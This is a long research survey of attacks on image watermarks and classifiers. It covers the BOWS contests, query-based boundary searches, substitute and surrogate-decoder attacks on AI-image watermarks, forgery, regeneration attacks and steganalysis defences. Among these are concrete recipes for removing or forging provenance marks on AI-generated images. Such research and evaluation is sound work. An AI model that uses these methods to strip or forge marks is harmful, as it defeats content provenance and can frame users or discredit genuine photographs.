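The Break Our Watermarking System contest (BOWS) tested such attacks on a scheme that contestants did not control. From December 2005 to June 2006, the organisers offered three marked greyscale photographs of 512 × 512 pixels and an online detector. Contestants had to remove the mark from all three while keeping the PSNR above 30 dB. According to Westfeld's *Lessons from the BOWS Contest* (2006), the organisers allowed each internet address 40 queries a day at first, 5,000 from January and 3,000 from the end of March.

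Random noise removed the mark only at 17 to 20 dB, when the pictures were badly degraded, and the mark survived a reduction in brightness to four shades of near-black. For the first three months the organisers kept the algorithm secret, and the best team, led by Scott Craver, averaged 39.2 dB. The team degraded the images as far as they could while the detector still found the mark, and so discovered that it occupied 12 of the 64 frequencies in each block of 8 × 8 pixels. An attacker who knows this has to consider only 49,152 numbers instead of 262,144.

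Westfeld won the second phase, after the organisers had published the algorithm, but Westfeld's first attempt at a sensitivity attack failed. Starting near the boundary, Westfeld raised and lowered each of 4,096 frequency coefficients by 20. Raising removed the mark for 801 coefficients and lowering removed it for 801, but 308 coefficients were in both groups. That shouldn't happen at a smooth boundary, because if one direction leads out of the marked region, the opposite one leads further in. Westfeld's explanation is that the scheme's error-correcting decoder makes the boundary ragged.

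The second attempt used large changes to very few coefficients. Changing three of them by about 600 each removed the mark from a photograph of a strawberry at a PSNR of 42.6 dB. Westfeld then added a fourth coefficient, reduced all four changes to keep the PSNR from falling, and queried the detector. If the mark was still gone, Westfeld kept the new coefficient. After about 2,500 queries, the attack used 30 coefficients, and each needed a change of only about 80. After about 100,000 queries per image, around 95% of the pixels were the same as in the marked original and none differed by more than four grey levels.

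Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007, *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*) attacked the same images outside the competition, because one of the two researchers sat on its steering committee. They tried secret keys until all three images decoded to the same message. This took nine days on a shared computer, which mainly shows that the key was far too short. With the key, they could run the detector on their own machines as often as they liked, and they used the detector to test the Blind Newton attack as if they knew nothing about the scheme.

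| Attack | Detector queries | PSNR of the three images |
|---|---|---|
| Earl, a faster sensitivity attack | just over 1,500 | about 38, 35 and 36 dB |
| Westfeld, early stage | about 2,500 | 49.0 dB (one image) |
| Westfeld, final | about 100,000 per image | 60.7, 57.1 and 57.3 dB |
| Blind Newton, one full step | about 13 million per image (estimate) | 56.3, 57.0 and 58.2 dB |
| Key search, then a different message | almost none | 53.5, 56.1 and 56.9 dB |

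The estimate of 13 million queries follows from the published pseudocode. The attack runs a binary search for every pixel, and each search takes about 50 queries at the noise levels that Westfeld measured. At 5,000 queries a day, one image would have taken seven years. In that time, a stateful defence, which examines a user's sequence of queries, could also have detected the millions of nearly identical images.

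But the attacker can stop early. Comesaña and Pérez-González removed the marks at more than 40 dB after measuring the slope for only 4,096 of the 262,144 pixels. The flat-boundary formula predicts a loss of 18 dB from measuring one pixel in 64, which would put the three images at 38 to 40 dB. The formula also comes close for Westfeld's strawberry image, which was 11.7 dB below its final quality after 2,500 queries. The predicted gap is 12.9 dB for 2,500 useful answers about 49,152 coefficients. The agreement is partly luck, since Westfeld chose the first coefficients for their size and the boundary was ragged. Still, it suggests that the number of directions explored explains most of the difference in image quality between attacks that use few queries and attacks that use many.

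An attacked image just past the boundary is also fragile. A reviewer copied the attacked images from the paper's PDF, submitted them to the detector, and found the watermark again. Comesaña and Pérez-González reproduced this for two of the three images. When they applied a noise-reducing filter, the detector found the mark in all three, apparently because the filter weakened the attack's faint changes more than the watermark. The images made with the stolen key didn't have this problem.

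The second contest, BOWS-2, used the watermarking scheme Broken Arrows, whose designers expected sensitivity attacks. *Broken Arrows* describes how they sculpted and randomised the shape of the detection regions. The organisers initially allowed 30 queries a day, then lifted the limit in the second episode so that contestants could try sensitivity attacks. In *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2*, Westfeld (2009) got around the countermeasures and reported that a sensitivity attack can reveal up to one bit about the watermark per query, the theoretical maximum.

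### The same search on classifiers

Quiring and colleagues point out that the Blind Newton attack also works on a classifier if the attacker uses the classifier's answers in place of the detector's. By the time they wrote this, machine-learning researchers had started to develop their own "decision-based attacks", which use only the classifier's labels.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published the Boundary Attack in 2018. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves along the boundary towards the original photograph. Each step combines a random sideways move, at a constant distance from the original, with a small move towards it. The attacker keeps the step if the classifier is still wrong and otherwise tries another, without ever needing to estimate the slope. This is close to Westfeld's rule of 2006, which also proposed a change that would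 be no worse than the current one and kept or rejected it depending on the detector's output. The Boundary Attack is more general because its moves are random and need no list of suitable frequencies, but it is inefficient, taking on the order of a million queries to converge on a large photograph classifier.

HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright in 2020, cuts the number of queries to thousands or tens of thousands. It finds a boundary point by binary search, estimates the gradient there, takes a step in that direction, and then searches for a new boundary point closer to the original. To estimate the gradient, it adds random directions to the boundary point, gives each one a plus or minus sign according to the classifier's answer, and averages them. Apart from a correction for unequal numbers of yes and no answers, this is Kalker's sum from 1998, though Chen and colleagues presented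 it as a new way to estimate a gradient.

Chen and colleagues' new contribution is a way to use a poor estimate of the slope. Their attack, HopSkipJump, starts with only 100 random directions. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, n is 150,528 and the formula above gives a cosine of 0.02, so the estimated slope is within about one degree of being perpendicular to the true one. This estimate would be useless for stealing a watermark pattern, but it is still eight times better aligned than a random guess. The attack repeats the estimate from one boundary point to the next, using more directions as it gets closer. Chen and colleagues also analysed how large the random steps should be when the boundary is curved, a question that hardly arises for a correlation detector.

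SurFree (2021), by Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, searches for the boundary without estimating its slope. Teddy Furon had also designed Broken Arrows with Patrick Bas, and he brought an idea from watermarking to this attack. Suppose the current adversarial image lies at distance d from the original. The attack picks a random direction at right angles to the line between them, and tries points along a circular arc in the plane that the two directions span. A point at angle θ on this arc is only d·cos θ away from the original, so any point that still fools the classifier is an improvement. If the boundary is flat, its nearest point to the original within that plane also lies on the arc. A short binary search over θ finds this point, and the attack then picks a new direction. SurFree draws its directions mostly from low frequencies, which reduces the number of dimensions to explore, much as the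 BOWS contestants did by finding the 12 frequencies. It was designed for limits of a few hundred to a thousand queries, most of which would be used up by slope estimates.

Binary search, averaging random directions and keeping a change only if the attack still works all appeared in watermarking first. Machine learning researchers added ways to make progress from very few answers and to follow a curved boundary over many small moves. The attacks also start from different images, but the difference is only one of convenience. A watermark attacker can degrade the marked picture until the detector no longer finds the mark, while a classifier attacker can start from a photograph of another class.

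### How far away the boundary is

Only part of the apparent hundredfold gain in efficiency between BOWS and SurFree comes from better attacks; the rest comes from the difference in targets. When the boundary is flat, SurFree follows the same formula as earlier attacks. After m random directions out of n, the change it needs is 10 · log₁₀(n/m) decibels worse than the smallest possible one. With 1,000 directions out of 150,528, the gap is 22 dB. If the smallest possible change has a PSNR of 60 dB, the attacker ends up at 38 dB, which most viewers won't notice, but if it has a PSNR of 40 dB, the result is 18 dB and the picture is ruined.

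These are roughly the distances that Gesny and Giboulot measured for the neural watermark detectors and for Broken Arrows, respectively. A gap of 20 dB corresponds to a factor of 100 in the number of directions. For their photographs of 1024 × 1024 pixels, with one brightness value per pixel, 10,000 directions would leave an attack on the neural detectors at about 40 dB and an attack on Broken Arrows at about 20 dB. The attack on Broken Arrows would be pointless, because a neural compressor removes that mark with much less damage and without any queries. The factor of 100 is calculated and could be well off, because real neural boundaries are curved. But it fits Gesny and Giboulot's general conclusion that, in realistic conditions, classic watermarking is more secure than the modern methods and at least as robust.

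The newer search methods have also been applied to watermarks. *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Zhang and Gong, 2023) adapts HopSkipJump to attack neural detectors that flag AI-generated images. The search starts from a compressed or otherwise processed copy of the marked image that already escapes detection, which is much closer to the goal than noise would be. The attack then needs thousands of queries, whereas the Blind Newton attack on the BOWS images would have needed millions. The saving comes partly from the better starting point and newer search method, and partly from the detectors' boundaries, which lie so close to the marked images that a rough direction is enough.

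## Attacking a watermark detector through a copy or its gradients

The attacks in the previous section measure a detector's boundary from its outputs. With machine learning, an attacker can instead train a substitute model to imitate the detector, then make an adversarial example against the substitute. The search for that example runs on the attacker's own computer, so the detector's owner can't monitor it for suspicious queries.

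### A substitute for Broken Arrows

Quiring and colleagues tried this on Broken Arrows in one of their case studies. Their attacker has many images marked with the same key, together with the unmarked version of each, and knows only that the mark is in the high frequencies. They trained a small network on 40,000 greyscale images of 96 × 96 pixels, half of them marked. The network takes an image's high-frequency coefficients z and outputs a number F̂(z), which is high if the image seems to be marked. To erase a mark, the attacker uses gradient descent to find the change t that solves

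minimise c · ‖z + t‖₂ + F̂(z + t)

The first term keeps the high-frequency coefficients small so that the attack doesn't fill the picture with noise, and the constant c balances the two goals. The descent continues until the network classifies the picture as unmarked with high confidence. The attacker then checks the result with the real detector and continues the descent if the detector still finds the mark.

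The attack removed the mark from all 250 test images at an average PSNR of 39.38 dB. Random noise at a similar PSNR did much worse.

Quiring and Rieck (2018), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking*, showed that the attacker doesn't need matching pairs. They trained a substitute on 13,050 marked photographs and 13,050 different unmarked ones, each of 128 × 128 pixels. They also borrowed from Carlini and Wagner the idea of using the network's raw scores:

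minimise c · (Z₁(z + t) − Z₀(z + t)) + ‖t‖₂

Here Z₁ is the score for "marked" and Z₀ the score for "unmarked". They attacked 225 images from each of two test sets:

| Test images | Accuracy of the substitute | Marks removed | Average PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by hand, with much texture | 75% | 100% | 35.60 dB |
| Dresden Image Database, smoother | 87% | 100% | 38.79 dB |

These PSNR values compare the attacked image with the marked one, while the earlier study compared it with the unmarked original, so the two studies' results are not comparable. The watermark had a PSNR of 43 dB. The attack therefore changed the textured images about 2.3 times as much as the embedder had, and the smoother ones about 1.6 times as much.

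A simple median filter also removed every mark, but it wiped out detail, and in two published examples its PSNR was 1.7 and 5.7 dB lower than that of the substitute attack. Specialised attacks on Broken Arrows, such as Westfeld's, preserved the images better than the substitutes did. The advantage of a substitute is that the network finds the pattern, so nobody has to analyse the scheme. The attack still needs thousands of images marked with the same key. Those images would also allow the averaging attack described earlier, although Broken Arrows makes averaging harder by choosing among 30 patterns for each image.

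### Why a rough copy is enough

The linear detector helps to explain how a substitute that misclassifies a quarter of the images can still defeat the real detector every time. Suppose that the substitute is linear too, with weights u that only partly match the secret pattern w. An image's content often affects the substitute's score more than the mark does, so the substitute misclassifies many images. But its gradient is u for every image, and moving an image against u always lowers its correlation with w, so the attacker only has to keep going until the real detector no longer responds.

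With a poor copy, the attacker must change the image more, which lowers its quality. If the cosine of the angle between u and w is 0.5, the change must be twice as large as with perfect knowledge, and if the cosine is 0.1, it must be ten times as large. In the linear example, an attacker with perfect knowledge needs to change an average marked image by half a grey level to bring it to the threshold. With these two copies, the change would be one grey level and five grey levels.

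Quiring and Rieck point out that this attack differs from ordinary adversarial examples, where the attacker can use any weak spot in the neural classifier. Broken Arrows is not a neural network, and the substitute only approximates it. If a change exploits a flaw found only in the substitute, the substitute outputs "unmarked" but the real detector still finds the mark. In the linear picture, such a change is at right angles to w, so it damages the image without bringing it closer to the real boundary.

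The attack can therefore work only as well as the substitute has learned the watermark. To check that the substitute had not simply learned to recognise noisier images, Quiring and Rieck added a watermark with a different key to the unmarked photographs and found that the substitute's accuracy did not change.

### Gradients from the decoder itself

If the watermark decoder is a neural network, an attacker can exploit its flaws directly. *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Zhang and Gong, 2023) studies this case alongside the query attack described earlier. Its white-box attacker has the decoder but doesn't know the owner's message or the detection threshold. This assumption is realistic because Stable Diffusion's decoder is public, and an attacker could extract a decoder from a phone app or obtain one leaked by a partner company.

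The obvious attack is to flip every bit that the decoder reads. This defeats a detector that checks only for a high number of matching bits, but Jiang and colleagues found that it is easily countered with a two-sided detector, which also flags images that match almost none of the owner's bits. A clean image matches about half of the bits by chance, so a very low count is as suspicious as a very high one.

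The better attack makes the image look clean. The attacker draws a random message m′ and solves

minimise L(D(x̃ + δ), m′) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ r

where x̃ is the marked image, D the decoder and L the distance between two messages. Projected gradient descent looks for a solution within the limit r, and a binary search finds the smallest r that works. A random message matches about half of the owner's bits whatever they are, so the attacker doesn't need to know them.

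With a 30-bit message, a two-sided detector might flag an image if more than 25 or fewer than 5 bits match. About one random message in 17,000 would be flagged. A successful attack makes the decoded message effectively random, so the detector catches an attacked image no more often than it wrongly flags a clean one. Moving the threshold doesn't help the owner, because any setting that catches more attacked images also flags clean images at the same higher rate.

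Jiang and colleagues tested the attack on HiDDeN, with 30-bit watermarks, and on UDH, another trained scheme, with 256-bit watermarks. JPEG compression, blurring, noise and changes in brightness never removed the watermark when they were limited to the same perturbation size as the attack.

### Copies of a decoder the attacker has never seen

An attacker without access to the decoder can train a surrogate, a watermarking network of the same kind, and attack that instead. Jiang and colleagues found that this worked poorly. The success rate of an attack with one surrogate fell to zero as they lowered the detection threshold, because the surrogate and the target decoded different messages from the same image.

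Two image classifiers may both have learned about dogs and cats, but two watermarking networks have no common subject to learn. Each encoder and decoder pair learns its own private code during training, and a different random seed can produce a different code. Zhu and colleagues had seen the same effect when their steganalyser failed on a copy of HiDDeN trained from a new seed.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks*, overcame this by training up to 100 surrogates. The attacker has no access to the target decoder or to any detection service. Each surrogate Sᵢ learns from a different random sample of images, and the attacker looks for one perturbation that affects them all:

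minimise (1/k) · Σᵢ L(Sᵢ(x̃ + δ), mᵢ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ r

Here k is the number of surrogates, and mᵢ is the message that surrogate i decodes from the marked image, but with every bit inverted. The search stops early because a two-sided detector would detect the attack if all the bits decoded by the target were inverted too. Attacking each surrogate separately and averaging the perturbations did not work.

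Hu and colleagues trained their surrogates on images from DALL-E 2 and attacked decoders trained on images from other generators. All the surrogates in these tests were small HiDDeN networks with 30-bit messages:

| Target decoder | Surrogates | Largest change to a pixel | Marks evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type, 30 bits | 40 | 23 grey levels | 100% |
| ResNet, 30 bits | 40 | 20 grey levels | 85% |
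| ResNet, 30 bits | 60 | 36 grey levels | 100% |
| ResNet, 64 bits | 100 | 38 grey levels | 85% |

These changes are much larger than those of a white-box attack, but each figure is for the most altered pixel in an image, so it overstates the visible damage. Hu and colleagues also report structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. It averaged more than 0.97 when they limited changes to a tenth of the pixel range, and more than 0.92 when the limit was a quarter.

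An attack using a mixture of HiDDeN and StegaStamp surrogates evaded five target methods at least 77% of the time. Two of these had certified robustness, but the attack's changes exceeded the certified limits. This was a fairly narrow test of transfer between methods, because four of the five targets were HiDDeN, StegaStamp and smoothed versions of them, and the fifth, Stable Signature, uses a decoder trained in the same way as HiDDeN's. With more surrogates, the attack also worked on a wavelet watermark used by Stable Diffusion, but Jiang and colleagues found that JPEG compression at a quality of about 80 is enough to erase that mark. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the attack would work against an entirely new method.

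The attack probably damages image features that decoders of this type tend to use. It is less likely to read or rewrite the target's message, because the surrogates' codes have no fixed relation to the target's. Damage to shared features would also explain why the attack needs so many surrogates and such large changes.

Qi, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Deep Watermark Security*, tested another kind of copy. Their attacker collects images from several companies and trains a classifier to recognise which company marked each one. A second network then learns to produce perturbations that mislead this classifier. With 30-bit messages, they report that the attack erased 96% to 100% of the marks. However, they count a mark as erased if a single bit changes, and random noise did about as well. These are the shares of bits that each decoder misread:

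| Watermark, 30 bits | Random noise | Four versions of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| FED | 41% | 40–41% |
| HiDDeN | 43% | 44–50% |
| Stable Signature | 19% | 14–30% |

The noise had a PSNR of about 27.5 dB, a typical change of 11 grey levels, and the images were only 128 × 128 pixels. These results mostly show that the decoders were fragile, and are weak evidence that the classifier had learned anything useful for erasing the marks.

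### A known method with an unknown key

*Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks* (Lukas, Diaa and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker knows which watermarking method a company uses but not its key, and has access to a weaker public image generator. The attacker generates a surrogate key with the same method and tunes the attack against it. If the method's own detector has no usable gradient, the attacker trains a network to read messages embedded with the surrogate key.

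One of their attacks adds adversarial noise to each image. The other passes the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it. The attacker tunes the autoencoder in advance to

minimise LPIPS(x′, x̃) − α · ‖m − m′‖₁

where x′ is the reconstruction, LPIPS is a neural measure of visible difference, m is the embedded message and m′ is the message that the surrogate key reads from x′. The tuned autoencoder keeps the picture and destroys the message, and it needs no further optimisation for new images.

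Lukas and colleagues tested five watermarks for image generators. Tree-Ring places a ring-shaped pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model generates the image, and the detector runs the model backwards to recover it. WDM and RivaGAN use trained networks, while DWT and DWT-SVD use wavelet formulas. The table gives the best attack on each:

| Watermark | Best attack | Marks still detected |
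|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | Adversarial noise, at most 2 grey levels | 5.2% |
| WDM | Tuned autoencoder | 2.0% |
| DWT | Tuned autoencoder | 0.8% |
| DWT-SVD | Tuned autoencoder | 1.9% |
| RivaGAN | Tuned autoencoder | 6.3% |

The detectors had a false-alarm rate of 1%, so the lowest of these figures are about what clean images would give. The preparation took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

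The autoencoder also defeated Tree-Ring, though it changed the images more than the noise did. The noise attack was much less general and did not remove WDM or RivaGAN, even with changes of up to 10 grey levels. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the keys of these two methods differ too much from one another for an attack on one key to transfer. Without tuning, the autoencoder removed only DWT.

All of these attacks used a single surrogate key, and Lukas and colleagues regard this as a sign of a design flaw. In the linear example, subtracting one key's pattern had almost no effect on a mark made with another key. If an attack tuned on one key works on others, the marks must share something that the key doesn't control, such as the part of the image where the method hides them.

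### Forging a watermark

Forgery runs the same search in the opposite direction. The attacker starts from a clean image x and solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to D(x + δ) = m

where m is the owner's message. This is the embedding method of Vukotić and colleagues and their successors, with the attacker in the embedder's place. An attacker who has the decoder can read m from any marked image. A clean image already matches about half of the bits, so the attacker has to flip the other half. The white-box removal attack flips about half of them too. Forgery may even need a smaller change, because the owner's embedder has pushed the bits of a marked image away from their thresholds, while nobody has done so for a clean one.

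Forgery can do more harm than removal, because a mark counts as evidence of an image's origin, while a missing mark proves little when cameras and many generators produce unmarked images. A forger could add an AI company's watermark to a genuine photograph of a crime so that people dismiss it as fake, or make an offensive picture look like the work of a particular user. Once forgery is known to be easy, people can also disown images they did generate. *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking* (2026) describes removal as only one side of the threat and cites realistic forgery attacks that don't require the decoder.

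Without the decoder, though, forgery is usually harder than removal. Almost any sufficiently large disturbance can take an image out of the marked region, but a forger has to move it into a small target region. Qi and colleagues tried to make images from one company pass as another's, where each company had eight valid messages. With 5-bit messages, their attacks succeeded up to 33% of the time, and random noise succeeded less than 1% of the time. But 5 bits allow only 32 messages, so each company's valid messages made up a quarter of the total. With 10 bits, one of twelve combinations of attack and watermark reached 14%, and the others stayed below 1%. From 15 bits upwards, no combination exceeded 0.05%.

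Attackers who own some marked images have better ways to forge a mark, such as the residual copying that worked well against StegaStamp. Quiring and Rieck note that their substitute could also be used to add a watermark, but they tested only removal.

### Regenerating the image

The main rival to these attacks doesn't use the detector at all. In a regeneration attack, the attacker adds noise to the marked image and has a generative model reconstruct a clean picture from it:

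x′ = G(x̃ + noise)

The model G has learned what photographs look like, so it restores plausible detail, but nothing in its training leads it to restore the watermark. The result is not an adversarial example, because the attacker doesn't search for a change that alters a detector's output. *Hide&Seek* (2026) compares regeneration to purification, a defence that removes faint adversarial perturbations from inputs before a classifier processes them. The same operation also removes faint watermarks.

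A competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024 tested both kinds of attack. Contestants received 300 marked images in each of two tracks. In one track they knew the watermarking methods but not the parameters, and in the other they knew neither. They could submit results for scoring up to five times a day. The score combined image quality with the share of marks that the detector still found at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

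Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, won both tracks, leaving 3.7% of the marks detectable in the first and 4.3% in the second. Against StegaStamp, they marked 1,000 generated images twice, once with a random 100-bit message and once with every bit inverted. They then trained an autoencoder to turn one version into the other, which took less than two hours on one graphics processor. The autoencoder's output had a PSNR of only 21.9 dB, but tuning further for each image and correcting colour and contrast raised it to 28.1 dB.

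Attackers could break the Tree-Ring watermark without a neural network, just by shifting the image seven pixels sideways. Copying the original leftmost columns back in hid the gap at the edge.

In the track without information, Shamshad and colleagues sorted the images by hand, using visible traces such as circles or squares in the frequency spectrum. They used the autoencoder where the traces suggested it. For the square patterns, they combined a weak diffusion model with the seven-pixel shift. Images without visible traces needed stronger diffusion and lost more fine detail. Captions from ChatGPT helped the diffusion model preserve the content.

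Regeneration alone accounted for only part of this success. Training the autoencoder on pairs of marked images required a working copy of the StegaStamp encoder, and the shift exploited a specific weakness of Tree-Ring. Four rounds of heavy diffusion also removed most marks but washed out the textures. Another entry, *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), came fifth among 65 participants and removed the mark from all 150 StegaStamp images with little loss of quality.

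### Which attack is stronger

*MarkNull* (2026) ranks regeneration and adversarial attacks as the most effective ways to remove a watermark. Which is stronger depends mainly on the attacker's access.

An attacker who has a neural decoder's weights clearly does better with gradients. Gesny and Giboulot's white-box attack needed a change of only about a quarter of a grey level, whereas the winning attack on StegaStamp, at 28.1 dB, changed the image by about ten grey levels. Gradients also let the attacker choose the message, while regeneration can erase a mark but not forge one.

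An attacker without the decoder usually does better with regeneration, because it needs neither surrogates of the right type nor any knowledge of the code. Shamshad and colleagues also tried adversarial attacks on an ensemble of image encoders, but these attacks failed to disrupt the watermarks. That failure may not extend to surrogates like those of Hu and colleagues, which were watermark decoders.

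Hu and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Their transfer attack evaded detection far more often than DiffPure, a diffusion-based purification method. But they required DiffPure to keep an average SSIM of 0.9, and the winning attack on StegaStamp reached only 0.82. SSIM penalises regeneration heavily because a model that redraws grass or hair changes many pixels, even if the new texture looks natural. An attacker who needs a convincing picture rather than a faithful copy can ignore much of that penalty.

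If the attacker knows the method but not the key, combining regeneration with gradients has worked best. The tuned autoencoder of Lukas and colleagues reconstructs the image, as in regeneration, but is trained with gradients from a surrogate key to destroy the watermark. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) describes a similar combination for attackers who have the decoder. At each step of the diffusion process, the attack also adjusts the image's compressed representation to mislead the decoder, which amounts to projected gradient descent inside a regeneration attack.

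Some newer watermarks survive regeneration. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) tested a scheme that hides the mark in a diffusion model's starting noise. The mark survived a standard regeneration attack at strengths of 50, 60 (the default) and 70 noise steps. This is a narrow range of settings for one existing attack, and Lukas and colleagues showed that an attacker can gain a lot by tuning a reconstruction to a particular watermark.

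## Finding adversarial images with steganalysis, and the reply from steganography

A change that people can't see may still leave statistical traces in an image. Steganalysts have searched for such traces since the 1990s, and in 2018 two groups applied steganalysis to adversarial examples, hoping to detect altered images before a classifier processes them. An attacker can respond by using steganographic methods to change an image without leaving those traces. Steganographers have also used adversarial attacks to get hidden messages past neural steganalysers.

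Liu and colleagues took the idea from Goodfellow and colleagues, who compared the effect of adversarial examples to "accidental steganography". Goodfellow and colleagues were describing how a linear model can pick out a faint signal, not whether a third party can find it. A perturbation could align with a classifier's weights and still look like ordinary camera noise, so only experiments can show whether steganalysis can detect such perturbations.

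### Predicting each pixel from its neighbours

Schöttle and colleagues tried one of the oldest and simplest methods in steganalysis. In an unaltered picture, the neighbours of a pixel give a good estimate of its value. The method estimates pixel i as

x̂ᵢ = ½ · (sum of the pixels above, below, left and right) − ¼ · (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

This is exactly right where the picture is flat or gets evenly brighter in one direction. The detector then averages the errors over all n pixels:

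p̂ = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ), with wᵢ proportional to 1/(5 + σᵢ²)

Here σᵢ² is the variance of the pixels around pixel i, excluding pixel i. If p̂ exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the image as adversarial.

The method depends on its weights, which reduce the influence of textured areas, where prediction is poor. Suppose a single pixel in a black area becomes 25 grey levels brighter. Its error is +25. The change also alters the estimates for its neighbours, giving errors of −12.5 at each of the four nearest and +6.25 at each of the diagonal ones, so the nine errors add up to zero. But the area around the bright pixel is still flat, while each neighbour now has a bright pixel beside it. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the error at the bright pixel therefore counts about 15 times as much as the others, and the score rises.

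Schöttle and colleagues tested the filter on handwritten digits that they had altered with projected gradient descent. They attacked two networks from Mądry and colleagues, an ordinary one and one that had trained on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.3. They set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean training images, and the filter then flagged none of the 10,000 clean test images. It caught these shares of the adversarial ones:

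| Largest change per pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 53% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 5% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 32% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 85% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 99.9% |

Attacks on the adversarially trained network are harder to detect because they change more pixels and do so more uniformly. If a whole block of pixels becomes 25 levels brighter, its interior produces no errors, because each pixel's neighbours have changed by the same amount.

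The filter and adversarial training still complement each other, because the filter catches the large changes that an attacker needs to fool the adversarially trained network. Schöttle and colleagues combined the two by sending an image to the network only if the filter had not flagged it. At every perturbation limit, the combined system either flagged or correctly classified at least 96% of the adversarial images. With the ordinary network, the figure dropped to about 50% in the worst case, because small changes that the filter missed were already enough to fool the network. (The paper also states that the filter separates clean and adversarial images perfectly from a limit of 0.31 for the adversarially trained network. Its own detection rates contradict this, with only 14% caught at 0.33.)

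The test was easy for the filter. The digits are almost pure black and white, and a change of 0.10 is about 25 grey levels, while steganographers usually change a pixel by one level. Grey specks on a black background are much easier to find than faint noise in a photograph of grass. The attacker also knew everything about the network but ignored the filter. Schöttle and colleagues consider it very hard to defeat both defences with the same image, but they didn't test an attacker who also tries to keep p̂ low.

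### Counting pixel patterns in photographs

Texture and camera noise make individual prediction errors in a photograph uninformative, so Liu and colleagues used two sets of features that count patterns of errors across the whole image.

The smaller set, SPAM, measures how likely each difference between neighbouring pixels is, given the two differences before it in the same direction. Differences are limited to the range −3 to 3, so there are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations. SPAM averages the horizontal and vertical directions into one table and the diagonals into another, which gives 686 numbers.

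The larger set, the Spatial Rich Model, uses 45 ways of predicting a pixel from its neighbours. For each one, it rounds the prediction errors to a few levels and counts how often each group of four adjacent errors occurs:

C(d₀, d₁, d₂, d₃) = number of places where four adjacent errors equal d₀, d₁, d₂, d₃

These counts are called co-occurrences. In a smooth sky, the most common group is (0, 0, 0, 0). If an attacker raises one pixel by one grey level, the differences along that row become (0, 1, −1, 0), so the count for (0, 0, 0, 0) falls and the count for a rarer group rises. A few such changes are not evidence of an attack, but thousands of them shift the whole table of counts. The rich model has 34,671 numbers, and an ensemble of simple linear classifiers learns which combinations indicate an attack.

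Liu and colleagues improved both sets by estimating where an attacker would probably change the image. The defender picks 100 wrong classes at random and computes the gradient of the classifier's loss for each. Pixels with large gradients are likely targets, so the defender scales the gradients to values between 0 and 1 and averages them into a map P. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, which doesn't follow the gradient directly, the defender runs the attack towards all 100 classes and averages the sizes of the resulting changes. For each group of four pixels, the rich model then adds the largest of their P values to the count instead of adding 1, so groups that an attacker would leave alone hardly affect the result. The defender can compute the map from the suspect image itself, since a clean image and its adversarial version give very similar maps.

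They tested the detectors with 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and attacked the image classifier VGG-16. The table gives the average of the accuracies on clean and adversarial images:

| Attack | SPAM | Weighted SPAM | Rich model | Weighted rich model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 2 grey levels | 94.6% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 98.1% |
| DeepFool | 85.2% | 87.5% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
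| Carlini–Wagner | 68.7% | 81.6% | 89.5% | 92.9% |

The weights helped most against the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose changes are the faintest. The best detector correctly identified 93.4% of those adversarial images and 92.3% of the clean ones. An earlier detector that uses activity inside the classifier did little better than guessing.

These results would be less useful in practice than they look. If one image in a hundred were adversarial, only about 11% of the images flagged by the best Carlini–Wagner detector would be adversarial, because it also flags 7.7% of clean ones. Liu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack and suggest running several side by side. If four were used, covering the three attacks in the table and an iterated version of the gradient sign method, they would together flag between 8% and 17% of clean images, depending on how far their errors overlap.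 Running 100 Carlini–Wagner attacks on every incoming image would also be slow. The method doesn't work well on very small images, because they contain too few groups of pixels for it to count.

A more important question is whether an attacker could fool both the detector and the classifier. Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2017 that neural detectors fail against such an attack, because the attacker can follow the gradients of both networks. The preprint by Liu and colleagues argues that attackers "cannot" do this directly to their detector, which isn't a neural network, but the published version of 2019 says only that such attacks "are hard to be directly performed". Counting patterns gives no useful gradient, but that blocks only the most obvious attack. Bonnet and colleagues cite work from 2017 that had already used gradients to defeat another non-neural detector, one designed to detect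 image editing. An attacker can also avoid using the detector's gradient by choosing changes that are unlikely to disturb any such statistics, a problem steganographers had been working on for years.

### Rounding an attack to whole grey levels

Rounding an attacked image to whole grey levels, so that it can be stored as a file, cancels every change smaller than half a level. In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) showed that this often destroys the attack, and developed a way of rounding that preserves it. Their "Stega Glasses" paper of the same year extends the method to make the attacked image hard to detect as well.

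The attacker first runs any standard attack, which gives a perturbation pᵢ for each pixel value. A second step replaces it with a whole number ℓᵢ from a short list of d candidates around pᵢ. If pᵢ is 1.3, the choices are 1 and 2 when d = 2, and 0, 1, 2 and 3 when d = 4. The attacker solves

minimise Σᵢ wᵢ(ℓᵢ) subject to L(ℓ) < 0

L(ℓ) = log P(correct class) − log P(wrong class)

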